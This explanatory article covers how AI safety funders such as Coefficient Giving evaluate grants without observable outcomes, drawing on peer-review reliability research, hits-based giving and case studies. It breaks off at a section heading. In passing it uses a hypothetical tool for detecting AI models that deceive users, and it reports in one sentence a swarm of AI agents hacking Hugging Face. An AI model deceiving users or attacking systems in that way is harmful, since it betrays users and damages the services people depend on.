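# How AI safety grants and research organizations are judged without measured outcomes

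## Why AI safety funders cannot measure what their grants achieve

AI safety funders are foundations, pooled funds and individual donors that pay for work meant to lower the risk of severe harm from artificial intelligence. They fund technical research on keeping AI systems under control, policy work, training programs and new organizations. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. No funder in the field can observe how much its grants reduce the risk of a catastrophe, so funders have to judge grants by substitutes for measured outcomes, such as expert opinion, forecasts, citation counts, applicants' past results and reviews of finished grants.

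### Outputs, outcomes and counterfactual impact

In a feedback loop, someone observes the result of a decision and uses it to improve the next one. To see where the loop breaks, suppose a funder gives two researchers $300,000 for 18 months of work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model as it produces an answer. The researchers plan to build a tool that warns when a model is deceiving its user.

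The grant's inputs are money, the researchers' time and computing power. Its outputs are what it directly produces: a paper, some software and what two people learned. The outcome is the change the funder wanted, in this case a lower risk of harm from AI. The software can contribute to that outcome only if an AI company hears of it, runs it on a model that deceives people, believes the warning, and then fixes the model or holds it back. The funder can easily count the outputs, and can probably find out with a few phone calls whether a company uses the software, but it cannot learn how much safer anyone is.

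Even if funders could see the outcome, they would also need to know what would have happened without the grant, because counterfactual impact is the difference between the two. If the company's own engineers would have written a similar tool four months later, the grant's impact was four months of earlier protection, however good the tool is.

Funders of insecticide-treated bed nets are in a much better position, because researchers have run randomized trials comparing people who got nets with people who did not. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, gathered 23 trials with more than 275,000 participants and concluded that the nets save 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children they protect. For child deaths from all causes, Cochrane pooled five studies with 200,833 participants and put the risk with nets at 0.83 times the risk without them, with a 95% confidence interval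 of 0.77 to 0.89. The charity evaluator GiveWell, in *Mass Distribution of Long-Lasting Insecticide-Treated Nets (LLINs)* (2021), noted that the trials mostly lasted between six months and two years, and updated its cost-effectiveness analysis to match Cochrane's results. Eisele and Steketee (2011), in *African Malaria Control Programs Deliver ITNs*, used household surveys as a further check and concluded that national programs had achieved what the trials predicted. A donor still never learns which children a particular shipment saved, but can estimate its effect by assuming that the average measured in the trials carries over.

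### The obstacles

The harm that worries AI safety funders most is a catastrophe that has not happened and may never happen. Bed net trials work because malaria is common enough for deaths to differ visibly between two large groups. A global catastrophe would affect the whole world, leaving no comparison group. Suppose a set of grants cut the chance of catastrophe over a decade from 10% to 9%, which would be an extraordinary achievement. The chance of a safe decade would be 91% if the grants had this effect and 90% if they did nothing. A safe decade would therefore be only 1.01 times as likely if the grants worked, so observing one would give almost no reason to believe that they had helped.

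Smaller incidents do give some information. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving had helped start, as one of two main outside investigators. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that the organization's early bets on AI now "look quite prescient." The episode is good evidence that Redwood had skills somebody needed, but we can still only guess how much its analysis lowered the risk of something worse.

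Results also arrive late. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a side project by some students connected with Stanford, a summer program to prepare software engineers for AI safety work. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. The project became MATS, a training program that now takes several cohorts of around 100 people a year and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). A review after one year would have found very little. A funder waiting for the later numbers would have had to make several more years of grants without them, and even the employment figure measures only how many alumni work in AI safety, not whether that work makes AI safer.

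Even after the results are in, a funder cannot observe what would have happened without its grant. If the invented interpretability project succeeds, its funder won't know whether it would have succeeded anyway. The presence of other funders makes this harder to judge. In the 2016 essay *Hits-Based Giving*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy warned about projects that look like a natural fit for another funder. A funder that steps in may only be paying slightly sooner than the other would have, or may be paying for something the other turned down for good reasons.

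People also disagree about whether some work helps or harms. An interpretability tool might expose deception, but the same insight into how models work might help a company build more powerful ones faster. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* calls this problem "sign uncertainty": not knowing whether reaching a goal would be good or bad. Its example is tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce catastrophic risk or might give the lead to countries with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy also calculated the effect on a hypothetical $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing. The grant's expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 a unit. If a third of the cases that produced nothing instead do 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 ×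 100) = 20 units. The cost doubles to $50,000 a unit, although the chance of success is still 40%.

Funders have to deal with disputes over whether a grant's net effect is good or bad, and the best-known case is Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn and now also from Moskovitz, asked a panel of nine outside organizations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose net effect people disputed. The opinions were not binding, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list of funders kept by the grant platform Manifund.

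Finally, a few grants may produce most of the value. A trial can estimate the average effect of a bed net because nets do roughly similar things for many children. But if one grant in 100 produces nearly all the good, a reviewer who draws 30 grants at random has a 74% chance (0.99 to the power of 30) of missing it, and will report that the program achieved almost nothing. A reviewer who draws it will overestimate what the program achieved.

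Other fields share many of these difficulties. Karnofsky counted both scientific research and attempts to influence policy among the activities that are inherently hard to test in advance. Basic science has long delays and a few enormous successes, and a rival laboratory might have made the same discovery anyway. But its successes usually become visible eventually. The Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, one of Karnofsky's examples, led to crops whose yields could be measured. Policy advocates can't observe what would have happened without their work, and they face determined opponents who think it harmful, but they can see whether the law passed.

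The closest parallel is probably nuclear security. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force whose report, by Ash Carter and others, warned about Soviet weapons falling into the wrong hands. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar then introduced a law to help former Soviet states dismantle their arsenals, and by 2013 the resulting program had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. An Open Philanthropy post presented this as an example of how much technology governance can achieve, and Nunn said the report had an "astounding effect." But according to Carter's own account, quoted in a footnote to the post, the two senators and their staff were already working on a similar plan. So the foundations may have created the program, improved it or only sped it up. It is also impossible to count how many bombs the program kept from terrorists. AI safety differs mostly because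 it faces all of these obstacles at once and because the technology changes quickly while funders wait for results.

### Hits-based giving

Many AI safety funders respond to this uncertainty with hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail and expecting a few large successes to make up for the failures. Karnofsky's essay is the standard statement of the idea. He compares a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths with another that has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, so Open Philanthropy would regard them as equally promising. Karnofsky expected the best opportunities to lean toward the risky kind, partly because philanthropists don't need to make a profit or win over a majority of voters, and partly because venture capital works that way. He also cites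 historical successes, such as Katharine McCormick's funding of the research behind the contraceptive pill, but admits that survivorship bias may make the record look better than it is.

On this view, one failed grant is weak evidence of a funder's skill. If a skilled grantmaker succeeds with one grant in ten and a careless one with one in fifty, a single failure has a 90% chance under the first and a 98% chance under the second, so it barely helps to tell them apart. Thirty failures in a row are much stronger evidence, because the chance is about 4% for the skilled grantmaker and 55% for the careless one, a ratio of about 13. It therefore makes more sense to judge a funder on a long run of grants. A harmful grant is worse than one that achieves nothing, however, because the funder's successes then have to make up for the damage as well as the money.

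But this arithmetic assumes that someone can recognize a success. A venture capitalist eventually sees a share price, while an AI safety funder sees a paper that people admire, or a training program that has grown, and has to decide whether to call it a hit. Without an agreed way to decide, a funder can excuse any number of failures by saying that a future success will make up for them. Within months of Karnofsky's essay, Wildeford (2016) raised this problem in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to count the hits, and offered $1,500 to whoever would carry it out.

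Karnofsky conceded that the approach carries "a real risk" of overconfidence, and suggested ways to tell a bold funder from an arrogant one. The bold funder admits uncertainty, works hard to understand the case against its own ideas and keeps to ordinary standards of honesty. These criteria are reasonable, but they describe how a funder decides, and a careful funder can still choose badly for years if it has no results to learn from.

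### The funders and their budgets

Manifund last updated its list on November 1, 2026. It warns that many of the figures are best guesses and that some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | The funder's own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
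| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Upper limit of its plan for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M | Plan in a job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Expected payments from its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Its forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M (estimate) | $40M | Private communication to Manifund |
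| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | about $0 | $11M | Projection from grants to November 1 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | $10M | Estimate from a multi-year pledge |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Projection from grants to November 1 |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Money left by its predecessor |

The last row includes the 2025 grants of the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026. The rows total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving made up more than half of each year's total, so its methods matter more than any other funder's.

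Even the amount spent is hard to establish. Manifund added up two of Coefficient Giving's public grant lists and got $409 million. Coefficient's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, gives $351 million for 2025 across technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, up from $168 million in 2024. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It is also approving grants faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, and Coefficient approved $10 million for a new institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation.

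Much more money may come from people who work at AI companies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went public in November 2026, and about half of its staff take part in a program in which the company matches their gifts of shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites estimates of $23 billion in employee pledges and $53 billion in matching gifts at a price of $95 a share; by November 23 the price had fallen to $87.64. The seven founders have separately promised 80% of their own equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but their promises are not legally binding. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety rather than to causes such as global health or animal welfare.

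Forecasts of annual giving from the wider AI industry differ by a factor of about ten. One widely quoted estimate puts the new philanthropic assets at $370 billion. If donors spend 10% of that each year, they will give nearly $40 billion annually to all causes. Berger told Smith, however, that Coefficient has "basically no idea" what will come. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* pointed out that the rich gave away only about 1% to 1.5% a year in earlier waves of new wealth. At that rate, donors would give roughly $4 billion to $5.5 billion a year.

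Even the low figure would mean a heavy workload for a small number of people. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, wrote that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants there, also argued that Coefficient's staff have learned from more than a decade of watching what their grants did or did not achieve. But they could observe only the grants' outputs and more immediate effects, so this is a weaker kind of learning than GiveWell's.

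In a reply to that post, a commenter who had evaluated grants for SFF observed that SFF hires part-time evaluators who move millions of dollars after a month or two of work. The commenter argued that if this is good enough, Coefficient could do the same, and if it is not, SFF should stop. Muehlhauser answered that Coefficient had private information that counted against some of SFF's choices, and wondered whether grantmakers with more time would have decided differently. Both positions are sensible, but without a feedback loop, neither side had any outcomes to cite as evidence.

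### Five tests for a substitute

If funders must use substitutes, some will be better than others, and five tests help to sort them.

The most important property of a substitute measure is validity, which means that grants that score well on it do more to reduce risk. Nobody can check this directly because nobody can observe the risk reduction. Funders could instead test the measure in a field where outcomes are visible, such as medicine, or compare it with an intermediate outcome. For example, they could check whether companies are more likely to use tools from highly cited interpretability papers than from less cited ones.

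Agreement between judges is easier to measure than what a grant achieves. A funder can give the same interpretability proposal to two groups of experts who do not talk to each other and compare their scores. If one group ranks it near the top and the other near the bottom, the result depends on who happened to read it. High agreement does not prove that the scores are right, because experts who trained together can share the same mistake.

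A substitute measure also has to be available in time to affect the next decision. When the two researchers ask for more money after 18 months, the funder can see whether they published, but not whether their tool will work on the models of 2030. Faster measures tend to be less valid because the signs that appear early are mostly the ones furthest from the outcome.

Independence from the original decision matters because people defend their choices. A grantmaker who fought for the interpretability project has a motive to find that it went well. A second funder can lack independence even without such a motive. If it supports the project because the first funder did, its grant looks like a second opinion but adds no new information.

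The last test is resistance to gaming, or how hard it is to raise the score without doing better work. Researchers who know that their funder counts papers can split one paper into three. A funder can likewise raise the amount it gives by lowering its standards. Coefficient Giving describes the dollars it moves as a proxy for the number of good opportunities it is finding, but adds that moving money is not its goal and that it still turns down good proposals.

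## Expert judgment

A funder relies on expert judgment when it asks knowledgeable people how good a grant is and acts on their answer. The experts may give reasons or a score, but they don't have to derive their answer from a formula or a measurement. AI safety funders use expert judgment more than any other substitute for measured outcomes. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) once suggested comparing projects by the "micro-dooms" they avert per dollar, where a micro-doom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A project that lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points would avert 100 of them. By 2025 the same manager had decided that such estimates are too hard to get right, and that grantmakers "mostly just have to make best guess qualitative judgements."

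### Three kinds of expertise

Judging the two researchers' $300,000 proposal for a tool that detects deception in AI models requires three kinds of expertise. Another interpretability researcher knows the subject well enough to tell whether the method is sound and whether somebody has already tried it. Whether a working tool would reduce risk is a question of strategy, and answering it requires knowing how AI companies decide to release models, which dangers are most likely, and whether better interpretability would also speed up the development of more powerful systems. An experienced grantmaker can tell whether the two researchers will probably finish the project, whether their budget is realistic, and whether another funder would pay anyway.

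Few experts can judge every aspect of a project. An interpretability researcher may admire an elegant method that no company will ever use, and a strategist may like a plan that cannot work. An expert's opinion is therefore useful only if the funder knows which aspects that expert can judge.

### The argument for trusting experts

The argument for relying on expert judgment has five premises. Some people know more than others about what makes a grant reduce risk. They cannot write all of this knowledge down as rules, so a checklist would lose some of it. This knowledge makes their verdicts on particular proposals more accurate. Funders can identify these people. And people can become skilled at choosing grants without ever seeing how much a grant reduced risk.

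The first two premises are easy to accept, since an engineer who has trained large models will notice problems in a proposal that a layperson would miss, and often could not have listed them in advance. The claim about accuracy is empirical, and research on peer review bears on it. Finding the right experts is hard because a funder without measured outcomes has to choose them by reputation, credentials or how convincing they are, and all of these depend on somebody else's judgment.

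The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting errors of judgment, and Gary Klein for studying fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. In a 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions: the environment contains regular cues to what will happen, and the expert has learned those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, unlike stock pickers, who meet neither. The paper also cites a review of occupations in which experienced professionals had performed poorly, including college admissions officers and personnel selectors. Their work resembles grantmaking because they judge people from applications and rarely learn how the rejected applicants would have done.

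Researchers get fairly good feedback on their technical judgment. An interpretability researcher, for example, runs an experiment, sees it fail within days, and gradually learns which ideas tend to work. Grantmakers get some feedback too, because they find out who missed deadlines, who misled them and whose organization collapsed, and they can learn to predict those things. But nobody gets clear feedback on strategy, because the catastrophe it is meant to prevent has not happened. Kahneman and Klein noted that professionals may be skilled at some of their tasks and unskilled at others, and that they do not reliably notice when they move from one to the other. Observers can't tell from the professionals' confidence either.

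Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, whereas grantmakers also reason explicitly. Explicit reasoning helps mainly by letting others find the weak premise, and it does not make up for the missing feedback. An engineer can calculate whether a new bridge will stand without having watched many bridges fall, because the calculation uses laws that other people have tested. But reasoning about AI strategy uses premises on which informed people disagree, such as "companies will respond to warnings".

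### How far reviewers agree

Science funders have used expert panels for decades, and researchers have measured their inter-rater agreement, which is how closely independent reviewers of the same proposal match. A common measure splits the variance in scores into T, which comes from real differences between proposals, and E, which comes from reviewers scoring the same proposal differently. The reliability of one reviewer's score is T / (T + E), which is 1 if reviewers always agree and 0 if the proposal makes no difference to the score. The reliability of the average of n reviewers' scores is T / (T + E/n), so each added reviewer raises it.

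The best-known finding of low agreement among reviewers comes from a simulation of grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications under NIH procedures. The study found no agreement in either the scores or the written critiques. The outcome seemed to depend more on which reviewer received an application than on what was in it. Pier told the University of Wisconsin–Madison, for *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, that each reviewer was internally consistent, but reviewers differed in how they turned a given number of weaknesses into a score.

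However, the NIH had already funded all 25 applications, so the weak ones were missing. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) showed that if all the proposals are good, T is small, and reliability falls even when reviewers are as careful as ever. In a sample of 2,076 NIH applications of every quality, the reliability was 0.34 for a single reviewer's score and 0.61 for the average of three reviewers' scores. When Erosheva and colleagues kept only the better-scoring applications, the estimate fell to exactly zero for any group smaller than the top 69%.

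A rough calculation suggests that the lack of weak applications explains much of Pier's result, though perhaps not all of it. Pier estimated reliability at zero, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.14, using 25 applications from roughly the top 18%. If quality follows a bell curve and the NIH had picked the best 18% perfectly, a reliability of 0.34 across all applications would drop to about 0.10 among the winners, which is inside the interval. But the NIH picks imperfectly, so its winners differ more in quality. If it had chosen them by averages as reliable as those of three reviewers, the figure would be about 0.2, which is outside the interval. In a larger experiment, 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, and agreement was still low even though half the proposals were unfunded.

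*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in a much larger dataset of 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single reviewer's score was between 0.18 and 0.29, and the reliability of the average score was between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, the Norwegian Cancer Society would need eight reviewers per application, and the Foundation Dam, another of the funders, would need 14. Few AI safety grants get close to that many reviewers, and Coefficient Giving usually requires only two people.

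Hesselberg and colleagues found that specialists disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* examined another set of reviews and found that expertise made almost no difference to whether two reviewers agreed that an application deserved funding. Agreement depended much more on the quality of the application. Pairs agreed on 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Specialists who disagree more are not necessarily less accurate. Two specialists may disagree because each noticed something real that the other missed, while two generalists may agree because both were impressed by the applicant's university.

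Reviewers sometimes agree closely. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* covers a large European research program in which about three experts independently scored each proposal, and their scores agreed closely across grant types and years. The difference from the NIH may be due to the procedures, the applicants or the statistics, so the two are hard to compare.

The evidence closest to AI safety comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2014 its organizers sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 26% of them. Because few papers were accepted, this meant that each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If the committees had each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have rejected about three-quarters of each other's choices, so the reviewers did much better than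 chance. When the organizers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23%, and again about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the review had been rerun.

### Whether the scores predict anything

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, but the less they agree, the less accurate their scores can be. The correlation between a score and any other measure cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. The maximum correlation is 0.58 at a reliability of 0.34, and 0.78 at a reliability of 0.61. Reviewers who agree poorly could therefore still predict results fairly well.

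In 2015, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested whether review panels' scores predict a grant's results. They took 137,215 grants that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008, and compared each panel's score, from 0 (best) to 100, with the citations, publications and patents that followed. They compared grants from the same year and field, and adjusted for the applicant's earlier publications, grants, degrees and institution. A score one standard deviation worse, about 10 points, was still associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications, 14% fewer patents and 22% fewer papers in the most cited 0.1%. So the panels knew something that the applicant's CV did not reveal. This was clearest for the most cited papers, which is encouraging for hits-based giving.

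In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalyzed the same data and drew a gloomier conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within this group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. If two grants were drawn at random, one with more citations than the median and one without, the more cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

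These results are consistent. An explained variance of 1% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1. Chance alone produces correlations of around 0.2 in either direction in a sample of 25 grants, which would hide such a weak relationship, but only about 0.003 in a sample of more than 100,000. Li and Agha also included applications with poor scores, which are easier to tell from good ones, and they used panel scores, which average over more people than the individual ratings Pier studied. A panel can improve the results of a large program by a useful amount even though its score for any one application is almost uninformative. Fang and colleagues accept that the very best scores are informative, since grants scoring 2 or better received significantly more citations than the others. They doubt that scores from 3 to 20, where most decisions fall, are informative, and they propose that the NIH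 could simply hold a lottery among the top fifth of applications.

Both analyses cover only funded grants, so they don't show how good the rejected applications were. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes research by Park, Lee and Kim that partly addresses this by comparing proposals above the usual NIH funding line with a batch below it. The higher-rated proposals did better, but not by a large margin. The NeurIPS organizers also followed up the 2014 papers and found no correlation between review scores and later citations among the accepted papers, but some correlation among the rejected ones.

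Peer reviewers seem better at rejecting weak proposals than at ranking good ones. This is a problem for a fund that has many good applications and little money. The LTFF's managers scored applications from −5 to +5, and the average score needed for a grant rose from between 2.0 and 2.5 to 2.9. A change of that size matters only for applications the managers already liked, where experts' scores are least informative. Funders with growing budgets have less of a problem because they can fund most of the good applications without ranking them finely.

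When expert panels have made successful predictions, they have predicted citations. Panelists and the scientists who cite papers share a profession and its tastes, so panels may partly be predicting what their colleagues will like. Citations are an even weaker measure of success for AI safety funders than for other science funders, because a much-cited paper may do nothing to reduce risk.

### The reviews of MIRI

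In 2016, Open Philanthropy evaluated the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studied the mathematical foundations of safe AI. It asked its technical advisers and outside academics to review several of MIRI's papers. The reviews were unenthusiastic. Open Philanthropy compared the work with what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and its advisers doubted that the research would do much to reduce the risk from AI.

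Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite the experts' verdict on its research, explaining that it was uncertain about its own technical assessment and that MIRI had done valuable work in drawing attention to AI risk. The verdict seems to have affected the size of the grant more than the decision to make one. This is defensible, because the academics could judge the quality of the mathematics but had no special knowledge of whether MIRI was good for the field as a whole.

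In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as its previous grant. One main reason was a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy described as outstanding and interested in AI safety. The other main reason was that Open Philanthropy had made several other grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement of MIRI's approach.

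The first reason rests heavily on one person's judgment, and the second has nothing to do with whether the research was good. Since the favorable review concerned newer work, the reviewers did not necessarily contradict each other, and MIRI may simply have improved. But the peer-review studies suggest that a different outstanding researcher could easily have reached a different view of the same paper. A funder that seeks more opinions after disappointing reviews also has to be careful about when it stops. If each reviewer independently has a 20% chance of loving a mediocre paper, the chance that at least one of five will love it is 67%. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing its reasons, which let outsiders see how much depended on whom it asked. Neither grant produced evidence about which reviewers had been right about risk.

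### Putting relative values on grants

Reviews like these leave the final comparison unstated. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to make it explicit for nine grants, including $429,770 to Oxford for research on the global politics of AI, $1,135,000 for a class of AI fellows and $100,000 to Stanford for work on machine learning security. They estimated in hindsight how much more valuable one grant had been than another, counting only what would not have happened without the money. An earlier experiment, described in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022), had also collected relative estimates from six researchers.

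Each participant was to estimate the relative value of the grants twice, using different methods. One method used an app that showed pairs of grants and asked how many times better one was than the other. In the other, the participant arranged the grants in a tree, compared each with a reference grant in its category, and then compared the reference grants with a year of work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Participants gave ranges that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value. After seeing both sets of answers, they made a best guess, discussed the grants for an hour, and guessed again.

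Sempere was surprised by how inconsistent the participants' own estimates were. Five participants each evaluated nine grants using both methods, and in 19 of the 45 pairs, the participant's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap. The ranges were probably too narrow, as many spanned only a factor of ten. The instructions may also have left people unsure whether to estimate a grant's actual value or its expected value.

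Participants agreed that the grants differed greatly in value. Many assigned most of the value to a single grant and considered several others nearly worthless. One thought that the Oxford grant, which supported the group that became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), accounted for 71% of the total value, 3.3 times as much as the next best grant. Participants disagreed about whether some grants had done harm.

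After the discussion the answers were closer. On a scale where all nine grants together were worth about 100, the ranges for the Oxford grant were:

| Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 48 | 90 |
| −16 | 54 |
| 41 | 124 |
| 23 | 233 |
| 20 | 180 |

Sempere points out that all six ranges overlap, but overlap is easy to achieve when one range runs from 0.1 to 1,000 and another participant thought the grant might have been harmful. Sempere treats the convergence as weak evidence of accuracy, since people may have learned from each other or given in to social pressure.

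The NIH simulation gives a reason to be suspicious of agreement within a single group. In slides titled *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) reported agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion it rose to 0.67 within panels, but it was −0.05 between panels, so each panel had converged on opinions that the others didn't share. Sempere's exercise had only one group of participants. They were Sempere's friends and colleagues, and they had all received a briefing that contained some of Sempere's own opinions. Sempere suggested repeating the exercise with an independent group, which would be the right way to test whether other people reach similar judgments.

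Experts may seem to disagree about a grant because they are answering different questions. In the comments on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, people argued over what it would take to improve AI policy by 5%. One commenter thought a grantmaker with $8 million might manage it. Another replied that 5% was badly defined, that about 30 good explanatory videos might improve the US government's competence on AI risk by that much, and that any clarification would change the answer dramatically.

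For important decisions, Sempere recommends spelling out how a grant is supposed to reduce risk and estimating each step. The worked example for GovAI multiplies a 12% chance of human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that it is built in Britain, a 90% chance that DeepMind builds it, and an improvement of five percentage points in the chance that it goes well. Sempere gives the result as a 0.081% reduction in existential risk, but the four numbers multiply to 0.16%. Readers can easily find an error like this because the steps are visible, which they couldn't do with an overall impression. But Sempere based the five-point improvement, which matters most, mainly on GovAI's founder having taken a senior job at DeepMind, and thought a better figure might be below half a point or above five. The estimate therefore still depends on an expert's guess, though readers can see where that guess enters.

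The exercise took only 20 to 40 hours, about three to five hours per grant. Sempere estimated that the equivalent of 0.5 to 2 full-time workers could cover the 300 to 1,000 grants made each year by funders linked to effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible.

### Who the experts are

The backgrounds of grantmakers matter if results depend on whom a funder asks. In June 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that had just run out of money, published a census of AI grantmaking staff on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. It used LinkedIn profiles and official biographies to examine staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the LTFF and SFF. The census found six people who had worked in philanthropy outside effective altruism. One had spent a decade mostly raising money, three had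 managed or delivered services at charities, and two had held brief, unrelated jobs. None had chosen grants for a conventional foundation. Longview employed an experienced nuclear security grantmaker from the Carnegie Corporation, but to work on a cause other than AI.

The same writer had earlier counted four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate on these teams, and argued that the teams favor research because it is familiar to them. All five funders had turned the Center down, so the writer had a motive to find fault, and public profiles can be incomplete. But the basic finding is easy to check, and it matters because people with similar careers tend to make similar mistakes, so asking five of them may be little better than asking one. Some evaluators also rely on other people's opinions. An SFF evaluator who reviewed the Center said, "I was mainly deferring to what DC people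 told me."

The writer proposes that funders hire experienced outsiders and adopt written scoring rules. The proposal draws on the writer's five years of running competitions for homelessness funding, in which a program could earn up to three points for enrolling its clients in health insurance and up to eight for providing the apartments it had promised. One LTFF manager answered that no "functional fund in the world" has formal grantmaking criteria, which is false, since the NIH has them. Another grantmaker made the better objection that if funders score advocacy groups on meetings with Congress, the groups will arrange hundreds of pointless meetings.

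Written criteria would probably help somewhat. They could address the problem Pier found, that reviewers who see the same weaknesses give different scores, and they would show applicants what a funder wants. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more structured reviews to increase agreement modestly. But NIH reviewers already have an official rubric and still disagree. Homelessness funders can count apartments, so much of what an experienced grantmaker learns in such a field comes from seeing results, and those lessons may not carry over to AI safety. Knowing how to check references, structure a grant or spot a failing organization should carry over much better.

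*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), written by one of the LTFF's managers in a personal capacity, explains that the fund relied mostly on part-time grantmakers who spent most of their time doing the kind of work they funded, such as research or running organizations. It argues that full-time grantmakers have too little contact with that work and, without many years of earlier experience, rarely understand an area deeply enough to back a promising idea that others overlook or look down on. It adds that their past commitments make it hard for them to change direction when the field changes.

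The same manager concedes that dedicated staff are much better at handling many small applications and coordinating with the people who process payments. The LTFF often had too little staff time, and in 2024 it told the Center for AI Policy that it had too many applications to give any feedback. Part-time grantmakers are also more likely to know the applicants. A commenter on the closure announcement observed that in such a small field, many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the grantmakers.

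Muehlhauser, arguing for more grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, instead emphasizes what staff learn from years of following grants. Kahneman and Klein's conditions partly support both sides. Working researchers get quick feedback on research but little on grants, while full-time grantmakers see many more grants through to their outputs. Neither group gets feedback on strategy. Researchers should therefore be better at telling whether the deception detector can work, and grantmakers at telling whether its builders will deliver.

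A funder could test part of this fairly cheaply by giving the same applications to working researchers and full-time grantmakers, and asking each group separately to predict what the projects would produce in a year. It would then learn which group predicts outputs better and how often the two groups would have funded different people.

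## Combining the judgments of several evaluators

When several experts judge a grant, the funder has to combine their opinions into one decision, and the rule it uses can matter as much as the opinions. Suppose six LTFF managers had scored the tool for detecting deception on their scale from −5 to +5. If five gave it +1 and one gave it +5, the average would be 1.7, below the 2.0 to 2.9 that the fund required at different times. A project that all six scored at +3 would have passed. If any manager could have made the grant alone, the one who gave the tool +5 would have funded it.

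### Independent and shared errors

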